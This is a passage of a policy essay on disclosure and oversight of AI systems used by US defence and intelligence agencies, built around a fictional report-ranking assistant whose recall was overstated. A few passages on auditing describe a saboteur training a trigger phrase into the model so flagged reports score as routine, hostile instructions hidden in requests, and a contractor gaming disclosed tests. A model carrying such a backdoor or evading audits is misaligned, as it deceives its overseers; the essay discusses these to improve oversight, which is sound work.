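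However, the readers might share the habits of the analysts who ignored the port, and ignore it again. In a second check, the reviewer would list attacks and arms seizures from the past year, search the archive for reports that warned of them, and see how the assistant scores those reports. Vague reports look clearer in hindsight, so she should mix these warnings with similar reports that came to nothing. This check depends less on the analysts' judgement, but it misses any shipment that nobody discovered.

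### Model cards, datasheets and other formats

Several existing types of document cover parts of the record. A *model card* summarises a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A *datasheet* describes a dataset's origin, contents and labelling. A developer's system card covers the base model and its safeguards. A test master plan sets out the tests a system must undergo and the results it needs. A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The table shows what each usually contains, though individual documents vary.

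| Entry | Model card | Datasheet | System card | Test master plan | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and prohibited uses | Yes | For the data | In general terms | Purpose only | Yes |
| Proxy and rejected alternatives | No | Labels, but not alternatives | No | No | If the argument needs it |
| Base model version | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data sources and labelling rules | In outline | Yes | In outline | Test data only | If the argument needs it |
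| Objective or reward | In outline | No | In outline | No | If the argument needs it |
| Changed safeguards | No | No | Developer's own only | No | If the argument needs it |
| Regression tests | No | No | Comparison with older models | Planned tests | If the argument needs it |
| Test sets, thresholds and failed tests | Mostly results | No | Mostly results | Planned tests and thresholds | Supporting results |
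| Waivers | No | No | No | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Later updates | Version and date | For the data | New card or addendum | When revised | If kept current |

Most of these documents would not have revealed the recall error. The assistant's model card would report the 95% beside a sentence about intended use. Its datasheet would list the message log as the source of the labels, but the people who write datasheets do not normally connect labels with test scores. The developer would have written the system card before the assistant existed. The test master plan might require a recall of 90%, which the assistant would meet.

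A safety case would come closest. Its author would have to argue that the assistant finds nearly all urgent reports, and a critic could ask why the reports that analysts passed on should represent the rest. But the author chooses the evidence, so the critic might never learn how the contractor defined "urgent". Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. From the second level up, auditors would verify most or all of a company's safety case.

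Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed a stricter model card for military systems in 2026. Vendors would have to list known gaps in the training data, the conditions in which they had validated the system and those in which they expected it to do worse, the failures testers found, and the uses for which the system was not certified. This would clearly improve on voluntary cards. But the certification would come before a contract was awarded, and the centre's contractor chose its label afterwards. A card completed on ARI's schedule could therefore be accurate and still omit the choice that caused the error.

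An agency could attach the developer's system card, a datasheet and the test plan to the record, and write new entries mainly for what those documents leave out, such as rejected alternatives, changed safeguards, waivers and updates.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets

The Pentagon has already tried to get such answers. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helps the military adopt commercial technology, published guidelines in November 2021 with worksheets for the planning, development and deployment of AI systems. Eleven vendors piloted them in 2022. According to DIU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, some vendors' first answers were so short that officials could not meaningfully assess whether the project followed the guidelines.

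The unit thought vendors needed clearer instructions and examples. It estimated that each worksheet takes roughly 2 to 6 hours to complete, or 6 to 18 hours for all three stages, although risky projects could take much longer. This is a modest burden for the vendor of a military system. The government's part was harder to staff, because each project also needed a technical specialist and help from a team of technical and ethics experts. An agency without such people might not recognise a bad answer on a completed worksheet.

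Some vendors worried about trade secrets. One was reluctant to explain how it checked for unintended bias, in case this revealed something about its algorithm. DIU promised to keep the answers confidential unless the law required disclosure. It explained that it wanted a description of the vendor's metrics, and that source code was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for answering the question. These assurances resolved all of the vendor's concerns. The recall example supports DIU's view, because one sentence about the label would alert a reviewer to an error that she could not find in the assistant's code.

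DIU considered a worksheet successful if it revealed problems, even if nobody had solved them. DIU had more trouble after deployment. The department often lacked the staff or tools to monitor vendors' performance, so it depended on vendors to monitor themselves, and customers rarely set aside money for monitoring. Most vendors that reached deployment were slow or hesitant to share how they ran and maintained their models unless they had to. As far as DIU knew, nobody in the defence establishment had yet audited an AI system in use.

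These findings date from 2022, before the department used language models as widely as it does today, and it may have better tools now. But the entries on regression tests and later updates depend on monitoring, and an agency that cannot monitor a system itself can only copy the vendor's claims into the record.

### Access to the model and its data

Even honest staff might record something false without knowing it, because a contractor could describe the labels wrongly or install a different version from the one it tested. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit at their lowest level would miss gaps between documents and practice, because the auditors accept most of the company's statements. At the second level, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence and check that the model they examine is the one in use. They loosely estimate that a second-level audit would cost $1 million or more, compared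 with $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest level. These figures are for audits of frontier model developers, and a review of one assistant would probably cost less.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least *black-box access*, which means being able to send a system requests and see its answers. This access provides concrete evidence about the system. The centre's reviewer could use it to submit a long report that ends with a warning, then move the warning to the first line and resubmit it. If the score rose from 12 to 85, she would have good reason to suspect that the character limit had cut off the warning in the first version. She would need to send both versions through the centre's real message system, because the contractor's test program passes on complete texts.

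Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too limited for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, so they mostly find the faults they think to look for. If a saboteur had trained the assistant to rate any report containing a certain harmless phrase as routine, the reviewer could send it thousands of reports without ever using the phrase.

*White-box access*, which includes the model's parameters and internal activity, would give her better ways to search. A program could calculate which small changes to the model's internal representation of a report would lower the report's score most, then look for words that cause those changes. She could also retrain a copy of the model on a few examples to see whether a dangerous ability the developer had suppressed came back. These methods can fail too. Searching is harder with text than with images because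 words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that techniques for interpreting internal activity are still imperfect.

White-box access alone would not reveal the recall error, because the model had learned its labels well. The centre's reviewer would need what Casper and colleagues call *outside-the-box access*, which covers training data, code, documentation and internal test results. In their summary of auditing techniques, only this kind of access lets an auditor evaluate data and methods. The reviewer would learn more about recall from the message log than from the model's parameters.

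Charnock and colleagues combine the two kinds of access into three levels, which range from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They designed the levels for testing whether new models have dangerous capabilities. The levels suit the report-ranking assistant less well, because its reviewer may need comprehensive information about the data but only black-box access to the model. An agency could instead set the two kinds of access separately, as the researchers do in the taxonomy behind their levels.

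Agencies should also specify in contracts what access they mean, because researchers define "grey-box", an intermediate level of access, differently. Casper and colleagues use it for a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and exclude fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for access to logs, prompts and retrieval archives, but not the base model's parameters. An inspector general with a contractual right to "grey-box access" might therefore ask for the prompts and receive next-word probabilities instead. For similar reasons, Casper and colleagues say that readers need to know what access auditors had before they can interpret an audit.

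Reviewers also need time. Charnock and colleagues report that at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. Even 20 days would be awkward for the Pentagon if, as Michael said, the leading model changes every month, because the agency might replace a model before its reviewer had finished. It would then have to keep the old version available so that the reviewer or anyone else could repeat the tests.

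For some faults, no single organisation has all the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be a model update, poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the archive or a hostile instruction hidden in a request. The firm can examine its own prompts, logs and archive, while the developer can examine the model. Without their cooperation, a regulator who sees only the assistant's answers can be much less confident about the cause. The centre would likewise need the developer's help if the report-ranking assistant began to rank reports from the port too low after an update.

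## Who should see the record, and the case against disclosure

Even an accurate record is of little use if nobody outside the programme may read it, and agencies have serious reasons to keep it to themselves. The argument for showing it to outsiders has five premises:

1. Adapting a model involves choices that rest on assumptions, and a wrong assumption can change whom or what the system flags.
2. The people who make these choices miss some of the wrong assumptions.
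3. Outsiders can find some of the ones that insiders missed.
4. To find them, outsiders need a written record and enough access to check it.
5. Finding them is worth more than disclosure costs.

If all five are true, an agency should show its record to some outsiders. The argument does not establish which ones, and it depends on somebody acting on what they find. The cases described earlier give reason to doubt that somebody will. The Army disputed its auditors' finding, and Robodebt ran for years although officials knew it was inconsistent with the law. A reader's power to act on a finding therefore matters as well as her skill.

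Few people deny that adapting a system involves such choices. If most of them are trivial, as an engineer may say, the record should be short. The more serious objections are to the other premises.

### Mistakes that insiders miss

Ashley Deeks, a legal scholar and former White House lawyer, argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that secrecy can encourage sloppiness and groupthink, and that officials have the same cognitive biases as everyone else. This is a reason to expect that insiders will miss mistakes, even when they act in good faith. At the fictional centre, the contractor, the programme office and the director all learned what an urgent report looks like from the same analysts, so the label seemed natural to all of them.

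An agency can answer that it already has testers from outside the programme. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) fills this role for major American weapons. Congress created the office in 1983, and the Senate must confirm its director, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E. He gave the official reasons in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), writing that an internal review had identified redundant functions that no statute required and that made it harder to deliver the best systems quickly. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, ended its contractor support within a week, and estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

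The size of the cut depends on which staff are counted. The office had 94 staff before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), so it lost slightly more than half. The authorised civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) fell by two thirds, from a total of 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026.

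GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, which supports part of Hegseth's case. But it also found that they had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops. Ending contractor support also disrupted staff access to test data for about two months, because a contractor held the data. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173, though GAO attributes this to several factors.

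Members of the armed services committees wrote in a letter, published in August by Senator Warren's office (2026), that the department had still not supplied any analysis to justify the cuts. The signatories want Hegseth to reverse the cuts, so the letter is partisan, but much of its evidence comes from GAO. The promised savings are also modest compared with the cost of a failed programme. GAO estimated in 2026 that the Army had spent $1.8 billion on its IVAS headset, which equals six years of those savings. However, DOT&E was at full strength when the Army bought the headsets, so a larger office does not guarantee a better decision.

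DOT&E would probably never have reviewed the fictional centre's assistant, because it is not a weapon. The office does not oversee every weapons programme either. The letter reports that by February 2026 the office's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, which the military uses for rapid prototyping and fielding. GAO suggests that Congress consider whether to explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes and classified ones.

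The Pentagon has also turned to one of its vendors, Scale AI, to help design its framework for testing language models. The case for this is that Scale's engineers know how language models fail and the government employs few people who do. But a company that writes the tests for its own market has an interest in which abilities they measure. It may also, in good faith, overlook faults its engineers have never seen.

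Toh and Ayoub compare the trend to aviation, where the US regulator let Boeing oversee parts of its own safety work for about 15 years. Experts believe this contributed to the design flaws behind two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The comparison fits Scale's framework less well than it fits the industry's proposal to let "more mature vendors" certify their own software, because government testers could still apply Scale's framework themselves. The Pentagon could reduce the conflict of interest by letting vendors propose kinds of test while its own staff choose the data, set the pass mark, and keep the questions secret from every vendor.

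### Whether outsiders would do better

An official could accept all this and still doubt that overseers have the skill to find what insiders missed. Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment decades ago, and Toh and Ayoub write that lawmakers now depend on industry groups and experts with a stake in the outcome. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) asks whether members of Congress and their staff could evaluate technical information about AI systems even if they received it.

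This objection is largely right about the staff that overseers have now, but many faults can be found with less technical skill than it implies. A welfare recipient could expose Robodebt's averaging with her payslips, and an analyst who knows the fishing port could notice that two "urgent" labels in 100 reports looks too low. Few congressional staff, though, could work out whether fine-tuning had weakened a model's safeguards, or search for a trigger phrase that a saboteur had trained into it, so overseers would have to hire or borrow specialists for that work.

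Overseers also have trouble seeing how agencies use AI. Deeks uses the term *double black box* to describe two kinds of opacity that reinforce each other. Classification already hides much of what security agencies do, and AI adds systems whose users, and even programmers, often cannot tell why they gave a particular answer. An overseer who gets permission to ask about a decision may therefore learn that nobody can explain it. In a review of Deeks's book on the subject, Patel cites its example of legislators who may not know that an intelligence report relied on AI, and so may not know which failures to investigate. If an attack followed an ignored warning at the fictional centre, a committee might hear only the true statement that analysts had read every red report on time.

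Toh and Ayoub describe vendor secrecy as a third black box. Contract databases contain little information about a purchase's purpose or progress, and a sale through a reseller may conceal who developed the product. Suppliers to police and intelligence agencies have used intellectual property law and confidentiality agreements to make their customers withhold information. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, also has broad exemptions for trade secrets and commercial information.

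This secrecy can also keep information from the customer. In September 2025, an Army memo described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system that Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other contractors had developed. The Army could not control what users did or saw, which the memo attributed to the system's "black box" nature. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately.

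A disclosure record can show a cleared reviewer what the agency did and what the vendor supplied, but not why the assistant gave a particular report 12 points. It can still show what the assistant learned from and how it performed in tests, and most of the faults described so far would have been visible in that information.

Programme staff might also complete the record as a formality. The Defense Innovation Unit's first vendors gave worksheet answers that were too short to assess. Toh and Ayoub report that the unit removed the guidelines behind the worksheets from its website in 2025, and they could not establish whether anyone still follows those guidelines.

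It would help to ask "How many examples came from each source?", which somebody has to count to answer, instead of "Is the training data representative?", which is easy to answer with a yes. Spot checks would help more. If five of an agency's 40 records contain a false statement, a reviewer who picks ten at random has a 78% chance of picking at least one of those five. To notice the false statement, she would need access to the system and its data as well as the form.

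Disclosing a test also lets people learn to satisfy it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which compares openness in AI with openness in computer security, treats this as a real drawback of disclosing metrics. A contractor who expected reviewers to swap the port's name for another could train the assistant to ignore port names but leave it biased against the dialect spoken at that port. Reviewers can limit this by varying their tests, but they also have to keep their samples secret from the contractor.

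### Enemies who learn the weaknesses

An enemy who saw the record could exploit a weakness before the agency fixed it. For example, smugglers who knew that the assistant gave low scores to reports about the port would have reason to send more weapons through it.

Security specialists have argued about this problem for more than a century. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy captured it. Claude Shannon later put the same idea as "The enemy knows the system being used." The reasoning is that a flaw exists whether or not anybody describes it. The smugglers could discover the port's advantage by noticing that nobody intercepts their shipments, and secrecy would then mainly hide the problem from the people who could correct it.

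*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* accepts that concealment makes an attack somewhat harder and objects mainly to relying on it. Security researchers usually practise *coordinated disclosure*, in which they tell whoever can fix a flaw, allow time for the repair, and only then publish. This practice suits AI systems less well. Correcting the assistant could require new labels, further training and another round of tests, so the flaw might remain exploitable for months. Some details would also remain useful to an enemy indefinitely. If couriers had read the list of SKYNET's inputs, they could have stopped switching off their phones and changing SIM cards, which would have removed clues that no software update could restore.

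The objection is therefore strong against publishing the whole record but much weaker against showing it to a few cleared people. Some risk remains even then, because a cleared person can leak the record, just as Snowden leaked the slides that revealed SKYNET to the public. A collection of records would also attract foreign spies, since it would describe the known faults of many systems in one place. Agencies should probably keep each record with the system it describes and give reviewers only the records they need.

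### Trade secrets and data rights

A vendor may fear that disclosure will show competitors how it trained its model. This is reasonable because the outsiders best able to examine a language model often come from rival companies or may later join them. Reviewers can sign confidentiality agreements, and an agency can exclude anyone with recent ties to a competitor.

Most of the record covers things the vendor has little reason to protect. The fictional centre itself chose the cut-off of 40, waived the live trial and forgot about the 2,000-character limit. A reviewer seldom needs the developer's real secrets, such as how it built the base model, to find such faults. The contractor's fine-tuning method is harder to decide on, because it may have commercial value, but the centre cannot understand its own assistant without knowing what the contractor rewarded.

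Whether the centre may see and share this information depends on *data rights*, the contract terms that set what technical information about a purchased system the government may see, use and pass on. The Pentagon made its 2025 awards to four AI companies under "other transaction" agreements, a flexible kind of contract for prototypes. According to Toh and Ayoub, these agreements give contractors more freedom to keep the intellectual property in technology the government paid them to develop. An agency that leaves data rights out of the contract may be unable to fully examine the system it buys.

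Leaving control to a contractor can limit an agency for years. Early in the F-35 fighter programme, the Pentagon left maintenance to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, which has made it difficult to oversee repairs and control costs. An agency buying an AI system has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the contract should let it inspect and copy the training examples, labels and test results, keep old versions running for tests, and show all of this to reviewers with security clearances.

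Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose reducing the need for vendors' secrets by having the state own the software around the model, including the part that logs each prompt, model version, triggered rule and human decision. The vendor's model would then be a replaceable component. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment, but the logging would help the fictional centre by showing that scores fell by ten points on the night the new model arrived. The logs would not show why, and Wei and Shu recognise this "audit asymmetry" as a problem for customers who can see a model only through its supplier's documentation.

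Vendors could refuse to sell on these terms. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* finds that disclosure has grown without crippling the industry, despite companies' long-standing warnings that openness about security would discourage innovation. Better evidence comes from the Pentagon, which insisted on a term allowing "all lawful uses" and turned to other suppliers when Anthropic refused. It could probably also obtain the right to inspect a set of labels if it wanted that right as much.

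### Delay

Review takes time, and a late system can lead to deaths just as a faulty one can. Hegseth has called the Pentagon's acquisition of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow", and in November 2025 the department began an overhaul, intending to accept more risk in return for speed. Accepting more risk can be sensible, but officials can only do so deliberately if someone has told them about the risk.

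Suppose analysts working alone would find 50 of every 100 urgent reports. The assistant finds 61, and a version with better labels would find 75. If the centre waits four weeks for a review before using the assistant, it misses 11 more of every 100 urgent reports than it would have with the assistant. The improved version then finds 14 more of every 100 than the original, so the centre makes up the loss in a little over three weeks. If the review finds nothing to improve, the centre does not make up the loss.

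The centre could avoid the choice by using the assistant during the review, since even the flawed version is better than none. This works because a low score can be corrected as long as somebody reads the report in time. It would not work for a system like Lavender, where, on the officers' account, an error could lead to a strike within minutes. An agency should therefore wait for the review before using a system whose mistakes would be irreversible, and otherwise review the system while using it. It also needs to be willing to change or withdraw the system afterwards, which is harder once a unit depends on it.

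*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* describes how security specialists gradually came to see time spent on scrutiny as worthwhile after hasty designs failed, sometimes seriously. They were not fighting a war, so their experience supports routine review more than a pause during combat.

### The possible readers

The table compares the people who might read the record.

| Reader | Clearance | Expertise | Independence | Power to act |
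|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | Yes, but short of secure rooms | Testing, though thinner since 2025 | Outside the programmes, but the secretary can cut its staff | Reports to the secretary and Congress |
| Pentagon inspector general | Yes | Auditing | Outside the programmes, inside the department | Recommends |
| GAO | Yes | Auditing | Works for Congress | Recommends |
| Congressional committees | Members and some staff | Little on AI | Separate from the executive, but partisan | Can withhold money and change the law |
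| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Yes | One technologist in 2023 | In dispute before the courts | Recommends |
| Courts | Depends on the case | Little on AI | High | Can issue binding orders, if somebody sues |
| Cleared outside experts | If the agency grants it | Can be very high | Depends on who hires them | None |
| The public | None | Wide but uneven | High | Votes, lawsuits and publicity |

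Few overseers have both the skill to investigate an agency and the power to make it act. GAO's auditors can investigate thoroughly, but according to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations in GAO's December 2025 report on weapons testing by August 2026. Committees can make an agency act, as Congress did when it withheld $350 million from IVAS, but they rely on others to tell them when to do so. A useful arrangement would have experts examine the system for an auditor, who reports to a committee.

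Cleared outside experts already do this kind of work. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit, supplied DOT&E with analysts and managed its test data. Hegseth's order stopped that support within a week, so experts are less independent than they look if the department they review can dismiss them. A contract with GAO or an inspector general would protect them better.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a plausible reader of the record because it reviews counterterrorism programmes, may see classified documents, and can ask the attorney general to subpoena outside companies. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposed in 2024 that Congress either expand the board or create a similar body, with explicit access to data, models and records of training and testing. The board would have needed far more resources for that role. In 2023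 it had 25 staff and a budget of $12.3 million, and most of its members serve part-time. Since its creation in 2007, it had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments.

The board's condition has worsened since then. President Trump dismissed two of its members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, without cause (James, 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*). The chair was also leaving, so only one member remained. The Record reported that the board could not open or close projects without a quorum, although its staff could continue earlier work.

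A district judge ruled the dismissals unlawful in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the ruling during the appeal. *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025) reports that the court then put the appeal on hold because of a related Supreme Court case. In June 2026, *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (Tuccille, 2026) still described the board as "in limbo". The appeals court heard the case in November. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports the two members' argument that Congress showed it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the president's executive office. If they lose, the president could dismiss any member whose findings displeased him, and a reviewer in that position might hesitate to report a serious fault.

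Courts can order an agency to change what it does, but somebody must first know enough to sue, and judges almost never examine military operations or covert surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves some surveillance in secret, is an exception. Deeks expects that the court would ask about an AI system's training data and error rates before approving surveillance based on that system. Patel is less sure, and suggests that Congress require agencies to include this information in their applications.

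Deeks also hopes for checks from allies and technology companies. Patel doubts that companies will restrain a customer they are eager to serve, and Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's systems shows that a company that tries can be shut out. An allied service may be in a stronger position. If it learned that the fictional centre's assistant had only 50 of the service's tips to learn from, it could ask how the assistant ranks those tips, and share fewer secrets until it got a satisfactory answer.

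### Tiered disclosure

Because these readers differ so much, an agency can give them different levels of detail instead of publishing or hiding the whole record. Under *tiered disclosure*, cleared reviewers get the full record, committees get a summary, and the public gets an unclassified version of that summary.

Arithmetic supports keeping the first group small. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a particular fault and a 0.1% chance of leaking the record, independently of the others. Five reviewers would then have an 83% chance of finding the fault and a 0.5% chance of a leak. Ten would have a 97% chance of finding it and a 1% chance of a leak. Expanding the group to 500 could add at most three percentage points to the chance of finding the fault, but it would raise the chance of a leak to 39%.

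The figures are invented, and the assumption of independence matters more than any of them. Five former analysts from the fictional centre might all ignore the port, so a sixth reviewer with the same background would add almost nothing, while a customs officer or a specialist in arms smuggling could add a great deal. The value of different backgrounds is also the best argument for publishing some of the record, because the people who know the port best may be its residents, who have no clearance.

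The table shows how the centre might divide its record after a review.

| Matter | Cleared reviewers | Committees | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Full statement, with prohibited uses | The same | The centre uses a commercial language model to sort intelligence reports |
| Meaning of "urgent" | The rule, the labelled examples and the rejected alternatives | The rule, and why it may mislead | The model learned from analysts' past decisions |
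| Accuracy | Every test, including the contractor's 95% recall and the reviewers' estimate of 45% to 79% | Both recall figures, with the reason they differ | Reviewers found the first test unreliable, and the centre is repeating it |
| The fishing port | Name, number of reports and scores | The model ranked reports from at least one location too low | Nothing |
| Waived trial | Who waived it, why and until when | The same | The number of waivers |

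The committee's summary is the easiest to distort, because its readers cannot normally check it against the full record. If the programme office wrote the summary, it could truthfully report a recall of 95% but leave out the doubts. The reviewers should therefore write the summary, or at least sign it, and be free to speak to the committee directly. Patel similarly recommends making agencies' internal overseers answerable to the relevant committees.

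Agencies also need to know when to send these summaries. Deeks models them on existing reports to Congress, such as those on covert action and offensive cyber operations. Patel points out that those reports concern separate events, while an AI system may run in the background all day. An agency could instead report particular changes. The centre, for example, would notify its committee when it changed the base model, the definition of "urgent" or the cut-off, or when a review lowered its estimate of recall by more than ten points.

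Part of this arrangement already exists for weapons. The law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report at the same time as any classified one. Writing both together makes it harder to delay the unclassified version indefinitely.

The surveillance court provides a precedent for the public tier. Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the government must review the court's significant opinions for release and publish as much of them as practicable. The published opinions, often partly redacted, describe how surveillance programmes work and how agencies have broken the rules. Officials had kept such programmes secret for years, and the article infers from their disclosure that agencies could reveal more about their AI systems than people commonly assume.

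But publication can come too late to be useful. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a ruling on the Section 702 surveillance programme remained secret in late November while Congress debated whether to renew the law behind it. Document requests can be even slower. Tuccille describes a lawsuit that the Cato Institute, a think tank, filed in 2024 to obtain records of how well the FBI had followed the programme's safeguards. The FBI identified 39,650 potentially relevant pages, and two years later it was planning to release the first 128.

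Agencies can also remove documents they have published. According to Senator Warren's office, by 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from DOT&E's website. The signatories consider this contrary to Congress's intent, although the passage of law they quote only requires DOT&E to submit the unclassified version to Congress. A public summary would be more likely to remain available if a committee or GAO also published a copy.

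Finally, an agency can publish a document on time but leave out the most important fact. The FBI uses AI to process and score tips received by phone, online and through social media, a task much like the fictional assistant's. It published a privacy assessment of the system, but a 2024 Just Security article found that the assessment did not mention AI. Congress or the White House would therefore need to specify what a public summary must contain, starting with whether the system uses AI and what it decides.

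## What present law and policy require

Congress and the White House have written many rules for military and intelligence AI, but these would do little to help an overseer find out how the fictional centre defined "urgent". To help her, a rule would have to cover choices about customization, fine-tuning or validation, require the agency to send information about them to somebody outside the programme, bind the agency today, and give officials little room to waive it. At the end of November 2026, no American rule fully met all four conditions.

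### Safeguards for intelligence agencies

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and a companion framework for how national security agencies should manage AI risks. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) lists some of the safeguards. Agencies had to consider risks such as unlawful discrimination and "possible failure modes", weigh costs against benefits, train their staff, provide for whistleblowers, and have an "independent reviewing authority" evaluate the system. An official at the centre looking seriously for failure modes would have had to ask which urgent reports the label misses.

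But the memorandum also gave agencies sweeping discretion to waive these safeguards, and Toh considered its fate uncertain in December 2025. In June 2026, President Trump issued another memorandum, NSPM-11. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*. Before relying on NSM-25, an overseer would have to ask each agency whether it still follows that memorandum.

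Requirements set in statute are harder to abandon than executive guidance. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets defence policy, and the fiscal 2026 version, which took effect in December 2025, has two relevant sections on intelligence agencies. Section 6602 requires the heads of these agencies to "track and evaluate performance" of the AI they buy or build, including its efficacy, safety, fairness and lawfulness. Section 6603 requires testing standards and benchmarks for models that are widely available to the public, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Toh welcomes both sections because they establish that the White House cannot treat governing national security AI as its business alone, but he calls them "threadbare" compared with the 2024 guidance.

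The main weakness is that the criteria are so general. If the centre had to report on its assistant's efficacy, it could truthfully give the 94% agreement with past analysts. "Fairness" might mean giving equal attention to reports from different ports, or it might mean nothing for a system that sorts cables. Toh says much depends on whether agencies turn such words into concrete specifications. That leaves the decision with the people whose assumptions need checking. As Toh describes the two sections, the evaluations stay with them too. Still, a committee can now ask for an evaluation knowing that the law requires one.

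Section 6602 also directs the agencies to write model contract terms that address technical data rights and "minimize dependency on proprietary information". It does not require the agencies to use those terms, so a programme office could sign a contract without them.

Congress has made stricter demands of contractors about pricing. Since the 1960s it has required many of them to certify that their cost and pricing data is "accurate, complete, and current", and the Pentagon can reduce the price if a contractor knowingly supplied false data. A similar certificate for training data and test results would give a contractor a financial reason to check its answers. However, Congress is narrowing the pricing requirement. The fiscal 2026 act raised the contract size that triggers it from $2 million to $10 million and exempted "nontraditional" contractors, which Toh expects to include many technology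 companies.

### The weapons directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets policy on autonomous weapons, which it defines as systems that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve it before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman approve it again before troops use it. The second approval lets officials compare what the contractor built with what it proposed.

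The directive also requires testers to repeat software tests after a change, to confirm that critical safety features still work. This sort of regression testing might have caught the ten-point fall in the fictional assistant's scores, but the rule covers only the safety features of weapons.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approvals for an "urgent military need". Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. Earlier acts require a briefing whenever the Pentagon changes the directive, and annual reports until the end of 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 therefore bars the Pentagon from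 keeping a waiver secret from Congress, which few of the other rules do. The committees learn from the notice that officials skipped a review, but not what the review would have found in the training data or the tests.

The directive's largest gap is software that advises people. A program that ranks targets and leaves the choice to an officer does not select and engage targets on its own, so it is not an autonomous weapon, even if the officer rarely disagrees with it. The senior reviews therefore might not cover Maven, which staff use to find and choose targets, or an American system that worked the way the Israeli officers described Lavender.

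This mattered less when people did most of the planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said that the Pentagon had used a lot of AI decision support to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Planners used to ask software how to hit a given target, but now, he said, they also ask it which targets to attack and with what. A conventional planning staff has built-in checks because people with different expertise have to agree, but it is hard to tell how a model reached its plan.

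The Pentagon's DoDM 5000.101, issued in December 2024, comes closer to addressing validation. The manual covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Such a test could have exposed the 2,000-character limit by running reports through the centre's actual message system. But the manual is for testers who already have a system to test, and DOT&E would probably never review the assistant. The manual is also department policy, so the department can revise it without asking Congress.

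### Standards for the Pentagon's models

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act could eventually affect more of the important choices than any other provision in force. It requires the Pentagon to set up a team, led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer, to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department uses. The framework must cover performance standards, documentation of how a model was developed, testing procedures and validation methods. The team must also set the level of scrutiny for each model according to the risk of its "ultimate use". This is sensible because the same model may draft a memo in one office and rank warnings in another.

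Congress left the department to decide what good performance means. Basumallik and colleagues accept that fixed standards in a statute could soon go out of date, but they regret that the act leaves terms such as "governance structures" undefined. "Development documentation" could mean a full account of the labels, the reasons for them and the rejected alternatives, or just the developer's system card, resubmitted with no new content.

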